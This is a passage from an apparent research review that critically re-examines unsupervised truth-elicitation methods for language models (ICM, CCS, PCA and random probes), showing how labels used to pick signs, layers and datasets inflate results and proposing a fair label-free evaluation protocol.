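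Wen and colleagues had tested a related possibility, that any labels of roughly the right accuracy would work. They randomly corrupted true labels to match the accuracy of ICM's labels exactly, then compared prompts containing each kind. The ICM labels always did substantially better. This shows that ICM's mistakes do less harm than random ones, perhaps because they fit the model's own concept of the task. The result doesn't show that ICM is needed to find such labels, since a bootstrap also produces labels from that concept.

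### A weak baseline makes the gap look larger

The size of the gap depends on how well the model does at the start, and ICM's original prompts may have lowered that starting performance. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the prompts ended with an extra space. Llama usually treats a space as the beginning of the next word, so a separate space is rare in its training text, except before numbers. The model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but produces a number if a space is added to the end.

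Removing the space improved accuracy a little for zero-shot prompting and more for random few-shot prompting. A user could find this mistake without labels by looking at which words the model assigns the highest probability.

The difference was large on the blog posts, though Shrivastava and colleagues aren't sure that the prompt format explains all of it. They measured accuracy at about 75% zero-shot and about 78% with many true labels, while Wen and colleagues had reported about 65% and 80%. The new figures reduce the gap that an unsupervised method could close from about 15 points to about 3. Wen and colleagues presented this task as a case where ICM brings out an ability that humans lack, since their annotators scored only 60%. On the new figures, the model shows most of that ability with a zero-shot prompt.

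### Which part of ICM does the work

Wen and colleagues regard mutual predictability as the most important part of ICM. In their tests, removing the consistency rule often didn't worsen the best runs, but it made results less stable. On Alpaca, the search without the rule almost always gave every example the same label.

Others doubt this ranking. In the discussion under Wen and colleagues' announcement of ICM, a researcher supervising follow-up work wrote that they had become "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another person who tried to replicate ICM found consistency to be a much larger factor. Shrivastava and colleagues agree that consistency and bootstrapping are the most useful parts, but add that bootstrapping may raise mutual predictability indirectly, because the model chooses each new label in light of earlier ones. The two sides may therefore disagree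 less than they seem to. Fabien Roger is an author of both the ICM paper and the replication.

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested a probe built on the same idea, which looks for consistent labels that a linear probe can predict from one another. It did about as well as CCS, and both were often close to the supervised ceiling. They explain that a linear probe can predict labels well when a wide margin separates the two groups, which the confidence loss of CCS also rewards. An early test of this kind of probe on Llama 2 scored it on each dataset by the larger of its AUROC and 1 minus its AUROC, so labels again determined the sign.

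The words in the prompt may matter as much as the search. The second replicator credited part of ICM's success to "semantic anchors", words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" that indicate what the model should look for. They periodically asked the model to explain its labels. On TruthfulQA, it described one group as factually correct statements and the other as myths. On a set of moral dilemmas, it ended up sorting choices by restraint versus assertiveness, which is a coherent division, but neither side can be called true. As with PCA, the search seems to find a major way in which the examples differ, and the prompt helps determine which one.

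*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper on where the supervision in such methods comes from, offers a theory of when they should succeed or fail. It counts ICM among the techniques that matched training on true labels using only unlabelled questions and a pretrained model. For ICM on TruthfulQA, that description leaves out the groups. Any theory of the 90.9% would have to account for both the groups and what the model already knew.

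### More training data

ICM's match with true labels also depends on the size of the training set. Wen and colleagues used 2,000 to 2,600 examples per task, but GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many. With about 30,000 examples, Shrivastava and colleagues found that finetuning on true labels gained roughly another 10 points. Most of the simple label-free methods gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. (They didn't test ICM at this size.)

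Fixing the labels once at the start prevented the collapse but did not improve on the results from the smaller training sets. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a small training run mostly brings out what a model can already do, while a larger one teaches it something new, which requires correct labels. If they are right, the small training sets made the supervised ceiling unusually easy to reach.

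They also see no strong reason to expect these simple techniques to elicit superhuman knowledge from powerful models, because the techniques could pick out consistent and prominent human errors instead. Wen has argued in a separate discussion that unsupervised elicitation could work on superhuman tasks. The three benchmarks can't settle the disagreement, because on all of them the truth is prominent and people can already check the answers.

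## What remains under fair comparisons

The published score of a label-free probe depends partly on what it learned from the activations and partly on the labels researchers used to choose its sign, layer and datasets. Researchers can separate the two by giving the same labels to another method. If a random direction scores nearly as well after the same choices, training contributed little. If a supervised probe scores better with the same number of labels, a user who has those labels is better off training on them.

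### Random directions with the same choices

Results from untrained probes on UnifiedQA and GPT-J show how much accuracy can come from choosing the sign alone. With the better sign, random directions averaged about 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. CCS reached roughly 95% in the cases where random directions did best. Training therefore added about 20 points, not the 45 that a comparison with a coin flip would suggest. That is still a large gain, since it cuts the error rate from 25% to 5%.

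These tests covered only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90%. Selecting datasets this way used labels and favoured datasets where truth is easy to read. Random directions may do much worse on other datasets.

A random direction can reach 75% only if truth accounts for much of the difference between the halves of a pair. Suppose truth contributes a share $s$ of the total variance in those differences, and many unrelated features each contribute a little of the rest. A random direction's overlap with truth then behaves like a draw $g$ from a standard bell curve, while it picks up about the same amount of everything else whichever way it points. With the better sign, its accuracy is

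$$\Phi\left(|g|\sqrt{\frac{s}{1-s}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Averaging over all random directions gives

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{s}}{\pi}.$$

This equals 75% when $s$ is one half. So truth may account for about half of the variance within pairs on the easy datasets, and almost any search for a prominent direction should find it.

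The layer for a fair control must also be chosen in the same way as the method's layer. Suppose a researcher draws one random direction at each of 32 layers and uses labels to pick the best direction. The largest of 32 values of $|g|$ is typically about 2.3, which gives the last column of this table.

| Truth's share of the variance | Average random direction, better sign | Typical best of 32 random directions |
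|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | 59% |
| 10% | 60% | 78% |
| 25% | 67% | 91% |
| 50% | 75% | 99% |

The winning direction would do as well on new questions, so none of this comes from luck in the scoring. If truth has a 10% share, using labels only to choose the layer raises an untrained probe's accuracy from 60% to 78%. A CCS probe that scores 78% at its best layer would then be no better than this untrained control.

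Mallen and Belrose ran a control of this kind on their "Bob" models, which give wrong answers when that name appears. They drew ten million random directions and used easy questions in truthful contexts to choose each one's sign. They then scored the directions on hard questions in Bob's contexts and concluded that directions with a reasonable ability to separate true from false are "somewhat common". Canavan and colleagues tested their random probe at the layer that suited CCS instead of choosing the best layer for the random probe.

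Choosing signs for enough random directions amounts to supervised training. Each activation vector in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. A researcher could take 256 random directions in that space, use one bit of supervision to choose the sign of each so that it points towards truth, and add them up. The sum would use 256 bits of supervision and align with the truth direction about 16 times as closely as a typical single direction does.

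CCS also doesn't find a uniquely good direction. Researchers repeatedly retrained it on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, each time removing the directions it had already found, and got at least 20 orthogonal directions with similar accuracy on most datasets. But when they removed the single direction from the average false example to the average true one, which takes labels to compute, both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. Removing that direction eliminated all the information a linear probe could use, whereas removing the directions CCS found had eliminated only part of it.

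### The same labels spent on supervision

EleutherAI compared label-free and supervised objectives in their work on VINC-S. Averaged over all layers, the best mixes of its terms had an AUROC of 0.648, against 0.63 for the supervised difference between the average true and false examples and 0.611 for their version of the PCA probe. Some of the best mixes used no labels in the objective, so a label-free objective did at least as well as plain supervision, though it still needed labels to set its sign. EleutherAI tried many mixes and chose the best by their test results, which could account for some of the lead of less than two points over the supervised direction.

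They describe all the effects as small and the empirical side of the project as "largely unsuccessful". The term that used labels did no better than the variance term, which they had initially thought unprincipled. The way they read out the answer, by subtracting the scores of the two halves of each pair and averaging over paraphrases, had a large effect. This step needs no labels, and supervised probes can use it too.

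Mallen and Belrose found a larger advantage for supervision when they used labels to choose the layer. They measured how much of the gap a probe recovers between a floor, a probe that predicts Bob's wrong answers, and a ceiling, a probe trained on the truth:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

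The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so a share of 0.54 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71. All four probes in the table use contrast pairs, and their scores are for hard questions in Bob's contexts.

| Probe | Trained on easy questions in truthful contexts | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.75 | |
| Difference of means | 0.72 | |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.15 |
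| PCA probe | 0.54 | 0.36 |

The last column counts against the main argument for unsupervised methods, which is that they can train on questions nobody can label. Doing so made them much worse here, even though the researchers used true labels to choose the sign. Mallen and Belrose conclude that the methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised".

CCS and the PCA probe had one advantage in EleutherAI's experiments, which is that they rarely switched to following the model's false output in Bob's contexts. A probe of either kind that did well on easy, truthful examples usually did well on the hard ones too. Supervised probes were less predictable, particularly at later layers. This may be why the supervised difference of means leads the PCA probe by about six points of AUROC at the chosen layer, but by only about two in EleutherAI's average over layers. A user who can't choose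 a good layer therefore gains less from supervision.

Question wording also affected the comparison. On Mistral 7B, Mallen and Belrose replaced their single template with a mixture of at least ten. The share recovered by CCS fell from 0.67 to −0.01 and the PCA probe's from 0.59 to 0.06, while logistic regression on the same pairs fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. They then put the varied texts inside a standard frame that ended "Is the statement factually correct?" With this frame, the PCA probe trained on all questions recovered 0.67, slightly more than the 0.65 for logistic regression on contrast pairs. So training on unlabelled hard questions can sometimes help, although this result comes from one model and the probe's sign again came from true labels.

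In a footnote to the same paper, Mallen and Belrose say they used Platt scaling for CCS and treat it as nearly equivalent to choosing the sign on a labelled validation set. The description of the software package *CCS-Lib* doesn't specify whether its Platt scaling uses labels, but Belrose worked on both the paper and the package, so the package probably uses labels to set the sign too.

### What a handful of labels can do

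The supervised probes on the "Bob" models had up to 4,000 training examples, so we can't infer from their results what a user with ten labels should do. Learning curves for supervised probes trained on 1 to 50 labels would help, but the studies described here don't include any. A rough calculation can show what the best choice depends on.

The simplest supervised probe takes $m$ labelled contrast pairs, turns each difference so that it points from false to true, and averages them. Suppose this probe would reach 90% accuracy with unlimited labels. If the variance unrelated to truth is spread evenly over many directions, its accuracy with $m$ labels is about

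$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.28}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1-s}{m s}}}\right),$$

where $s$ is again truth's share of the variance and $\Phi(1.28)$ is 90%. The alternative is to spend the labels on the sign of a label-free probe. The table assumes that such a probe has already found a direction with 80% accuracy.

| Labels | Label-free probe, labels choose the sign | Supervised, truth has a 10% share | Supervised, truth has a 1% share |
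|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 61% |
| 11 | 79% | 83% | 66% |
| 51 | 80% | 88% | 77% |

A supervised probe is already slightly ahead with five labels when truth accounts for 10% of the variance, but it is still behind the label-free probe with 51 labels when truth accounts for 1%. However, a PCA probe finds the direction with the most variance, so at 1% it will find another feature instead if that feature has a slightly larger share. Label-free training would therefore save the most labels on the data where it is least likely to find truth.

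The calculation leaves out other ways to use labels, such as putting them in a prompt or adding a supervised term to the CCS loss. It also assumes that the labelled questions resemble the target questions. A user who can label only easy questions may get a supervised probe that works on those and fails on the hard ones.

### Detecting a change without choosing a sign

One experiment on the "Bob" models avoids the choice of both sign and layer. Instead of trying to tell which answers are true, Mallen and Belrose tried to detect when the model had stopped answering truthfully. They trained a probe at every layer and, for each question, collected all the probes' outputs in a vector $f$. From easy questions in truthful contexts they computed the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these vectors, and then they scored each new question by its distance from that reference group:

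$$\sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}.$$

Reversing the sign of the probe at one layer changes the corresponding entries in $f$, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ together, so the distance stays the same. Using every layer also removes the need to pick one. The detector's average AUROC for separating Bob's hard questions from hard questions in truthful contexts was 0.90 with CCS probes and 0.91 with PCA probes, compared with 0.92 to 0.95 with supervised probes.

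The detector still needs a reference set on which someone trusts the model's answers, and a user who picks that set by checking answers is using labels. A high score shows only that something differs from the reference set, and here that difference could be the presence of Bob's name. The comparison doesn't include detectors built from random probes, which might also score well because many features of the activations could change along with the context.

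### Data on which truth is not the main feature

Small changes to a text can hurt a label-free probe without hurting a supervised one. When researchers added "That's right!" after the answer, CCS became much less accurate at GPT-J's last layer, but logistic regression did not, so that layer still contained information about the answer. With the added words, CCS was more accurate eight layers earlier than at the last layer. On UnifiedQA, the added words made no difference.

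Canavan and colleagues tested this kind of failure on a larger scale, with distracting features, unbalanced training sets and questions that have no right answer. They compared CCS, the PCA probe and ensembles with random probes, several kinds of prompting, and probes trained on an easier labelled task. Their ceilings were prompts and probes that used true labels for the target task.

**Distracting features.** For each GSM8K problem, the model saw one correct and one incorrect solution and had to judge whether the first was more correct. The researchers then made one randomly chosen solution stand out. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when a professor in the prompt agreed with that solution. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when it had extra punctuation, and within 2 points when its tense was changed. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's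 opinion is more prominent in the model than punctuation or tense.

Average accuracy can hide how badly a probe does when the professor is wrong. The professor supports the correct solution half the time, so a probe that fell from 85% to 75% accuracy might be right 95% of the time when the professor is right and only 55% when the professor is wrong. The second figure matters more to a user who wants a check on popular errors.

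They also tried a normalisation method designed to remove such distractions. It sorts the contrast pairs into clusters and subtracts each cluster's mean. This made no appreciable difference to CCS or the PCA probe when the professor's opinion was present.

Distractions that occur naturally in the data caused similar problems. The researchers tested whether the methods could identify sexually explicit comments on a news site. Every method except bootstrapped prompting, which feeds the model's own answers back to it as examples, produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. This included the ensembles of PCA probes, which had resisted the distraction of political leaning on the fact-checking statements. A user without labels would not have known which method to trust on which dataset.

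Training on an unbalanced set of only correct GSM8K solutions hurt CCS and the PCA probe. Zero-shot prompting, random probes and probes trained on the easier task don't use this training set, so its proportion of correct solutions can't affect them. That makes them useful baselines for a user who doesn't know the proportion.

As one remedy, Canavan and colleagues suggest taking rough labels from zero-shot prompting and resampling the training set until these labels are balanced. They warn that the labels could follow a distracting feature, such as whether the professor agrees, in which case the user would balance the wrong property.

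**Questions without a right answer.** The researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and intermediate scores to the politics. With $G$ for the mathematics scores, $P$ for the political scores and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ for their means, the measure of success was

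$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}.$$

If the mathematics scores have a variance of 1 and the political ones a variance of 0.04 around the same mean, this comes to 96%. If both have a variance of 1, it is 50%. It approaches zero as the means of the two sets move further apart.

Every method without true labels for these questions scored below 60%, even though some ranked the mathematics solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. When the means are equal, a method scores 60% if its political scores spread about 82% as widely as its mathematics scores. Reversing a probe's sign changes neither the variances nor the distance between the means, so using labels to choose the sign can't have affected this result.

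Canavan and colleagues explain the failures in two ways. Some purely unsupervised methods learned to separate mathematics from politics, a very prominent difference in this artificial mixture. Others treated the political claims as ordinary factual questions, and bootstrapped prompting marked all the liberal answers as correct. The first kind of failure might be rarer in real data, where the questions without right answers look more like the rest.

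**Adding easy labels.** The researchers used labelled number comparisons to train probes, with or without the CCS loss, and to weight the members of ensembles. A weighted ensemble of random directions works much like a supervised probe trained on easy labels, because the weights determine its overall direction.

These mixtures sometimes beat the other methods, but none did so reliably across the difficulties. In early tests on GSM8K with distracting features, adding more kinds of easy questions gave similar results to using the number comparisons alone. The problem may therefore be the difference between the easy task and the target task, which more easy labels wouldn't fix.

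Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose the sign and the layer, so the scores for CCS may be too high, particularly on GSM8K. A user who chose both without labels should expect the same scores or worse. Prompting and the probe trained on easy labels needed no target labels to choose the sign.

### A label-free protocol

A full test would fix every choice before anyone compares predictions with the true answers. It could run as follows.

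1. Choose the datasets in advance, including some where truth is unlikely to be the most prominent feature. Don't drop a dataset because a supervised probe does badly on it. Take the questions as they come, and balance the answers only where shuffling or reversing the options does so automatically.
2. Write several wordings of the question without scoring any of them, and average the probe's outputs over all of them.
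3. Fix the layer and token, for example the middle layer and the first token after which the model has seen both the question and the answer. If results on other labelled tasks guided this choice, count those labels.
4. Train on the unlabelled questions with settings written down beforehand. The exact method of Schouten and Bloem has no random starts to choose among. With ordinary CCS, run it a fixed number of times and keep the run with the lowest loss on held-out questions.
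5. Choose the sign from obvious questions outside the target task, or from agreement with the model's own answers. Write down which rule applies and what happens if the two disagree.
6. Set the dividing line between "Yes" and "No" without using the true share of each. If no good rule is available, report only how well the probe ranks the questions.
7. Put random directions through the same steps, including the choice of layer and sign. Do the same for prompting, with the same wordings, and for a supervised probe trained only on the labels already in the budget.
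8. Save all the predictions and give them to someone who holds the answer key. That person scores them once, and the researchers report every dataset.

After this, the researchers can use labels to choose the best sign, layer and wording, one at a time, and report how much each choice raises the score. These results would show which choices most need a better label-free rule. Researchers should not use these results to change the protocol unless they test the new version on fresh datasets.

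The protocol takes little computation by current standards. A user runs each text through the model once, saving the activations from all the layers, and then trains linear probes on them. The hard part is finding datasets with trustworthy answers that the developers haven't already used to design the method.

### What existing results can bound

None of the studies described here follows the whole protocol. Burns and colleagues come close, but they used labels to balance the answers and choose the sign.

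The third column gives a partial estimate of the expected accuracy in the original CCS results if Burns and colleagues had taken each sign from agreement with calibrated prompting instead of from the test labels. The estimate uses the chance of a wrong sign calculated earlier for a dataset with 400 test questions and independent errors.

| Model | CCS, sign from test labels | CCS, sign from the model's answers | Calibrated prompting |
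|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 62.1% | 60.2% | 64.3% |
| DeBERTa | 78.5% | 78.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-J | 61.7% | 54.9% | 56.0% |
| T5 | 71.5% | 68.9% | 58.8% |
| UnifiedQA | 82.1% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| Mean | 71.2% | 68.9% | 67.2% |

The average lead of CCS over prompting shrinks from 4.0 points to about 1.7, and prompting is slightly ahead when T5 is excluded. The standard error of each average can be as high as 0.8 points, so sampling error could explain much of the remaining lead. If the probe and the model tend to make the same mistakes, the sign would be right more often and CCS would lose less accuracy. A sign taken from easy questions could restore the full 71.2% if it carried over to every dataset.

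Even then, nobody could say how much of the 71.2% came from training. Burns and colleagues didn't report results for random directions, and the later tests on UnifiedQA and GPT-J left out the datasets where a supervised probe scored below 90%. Testing random directions on all ten original datasets, with the same layer and sign rules as CCS, would supply the missing baseline.
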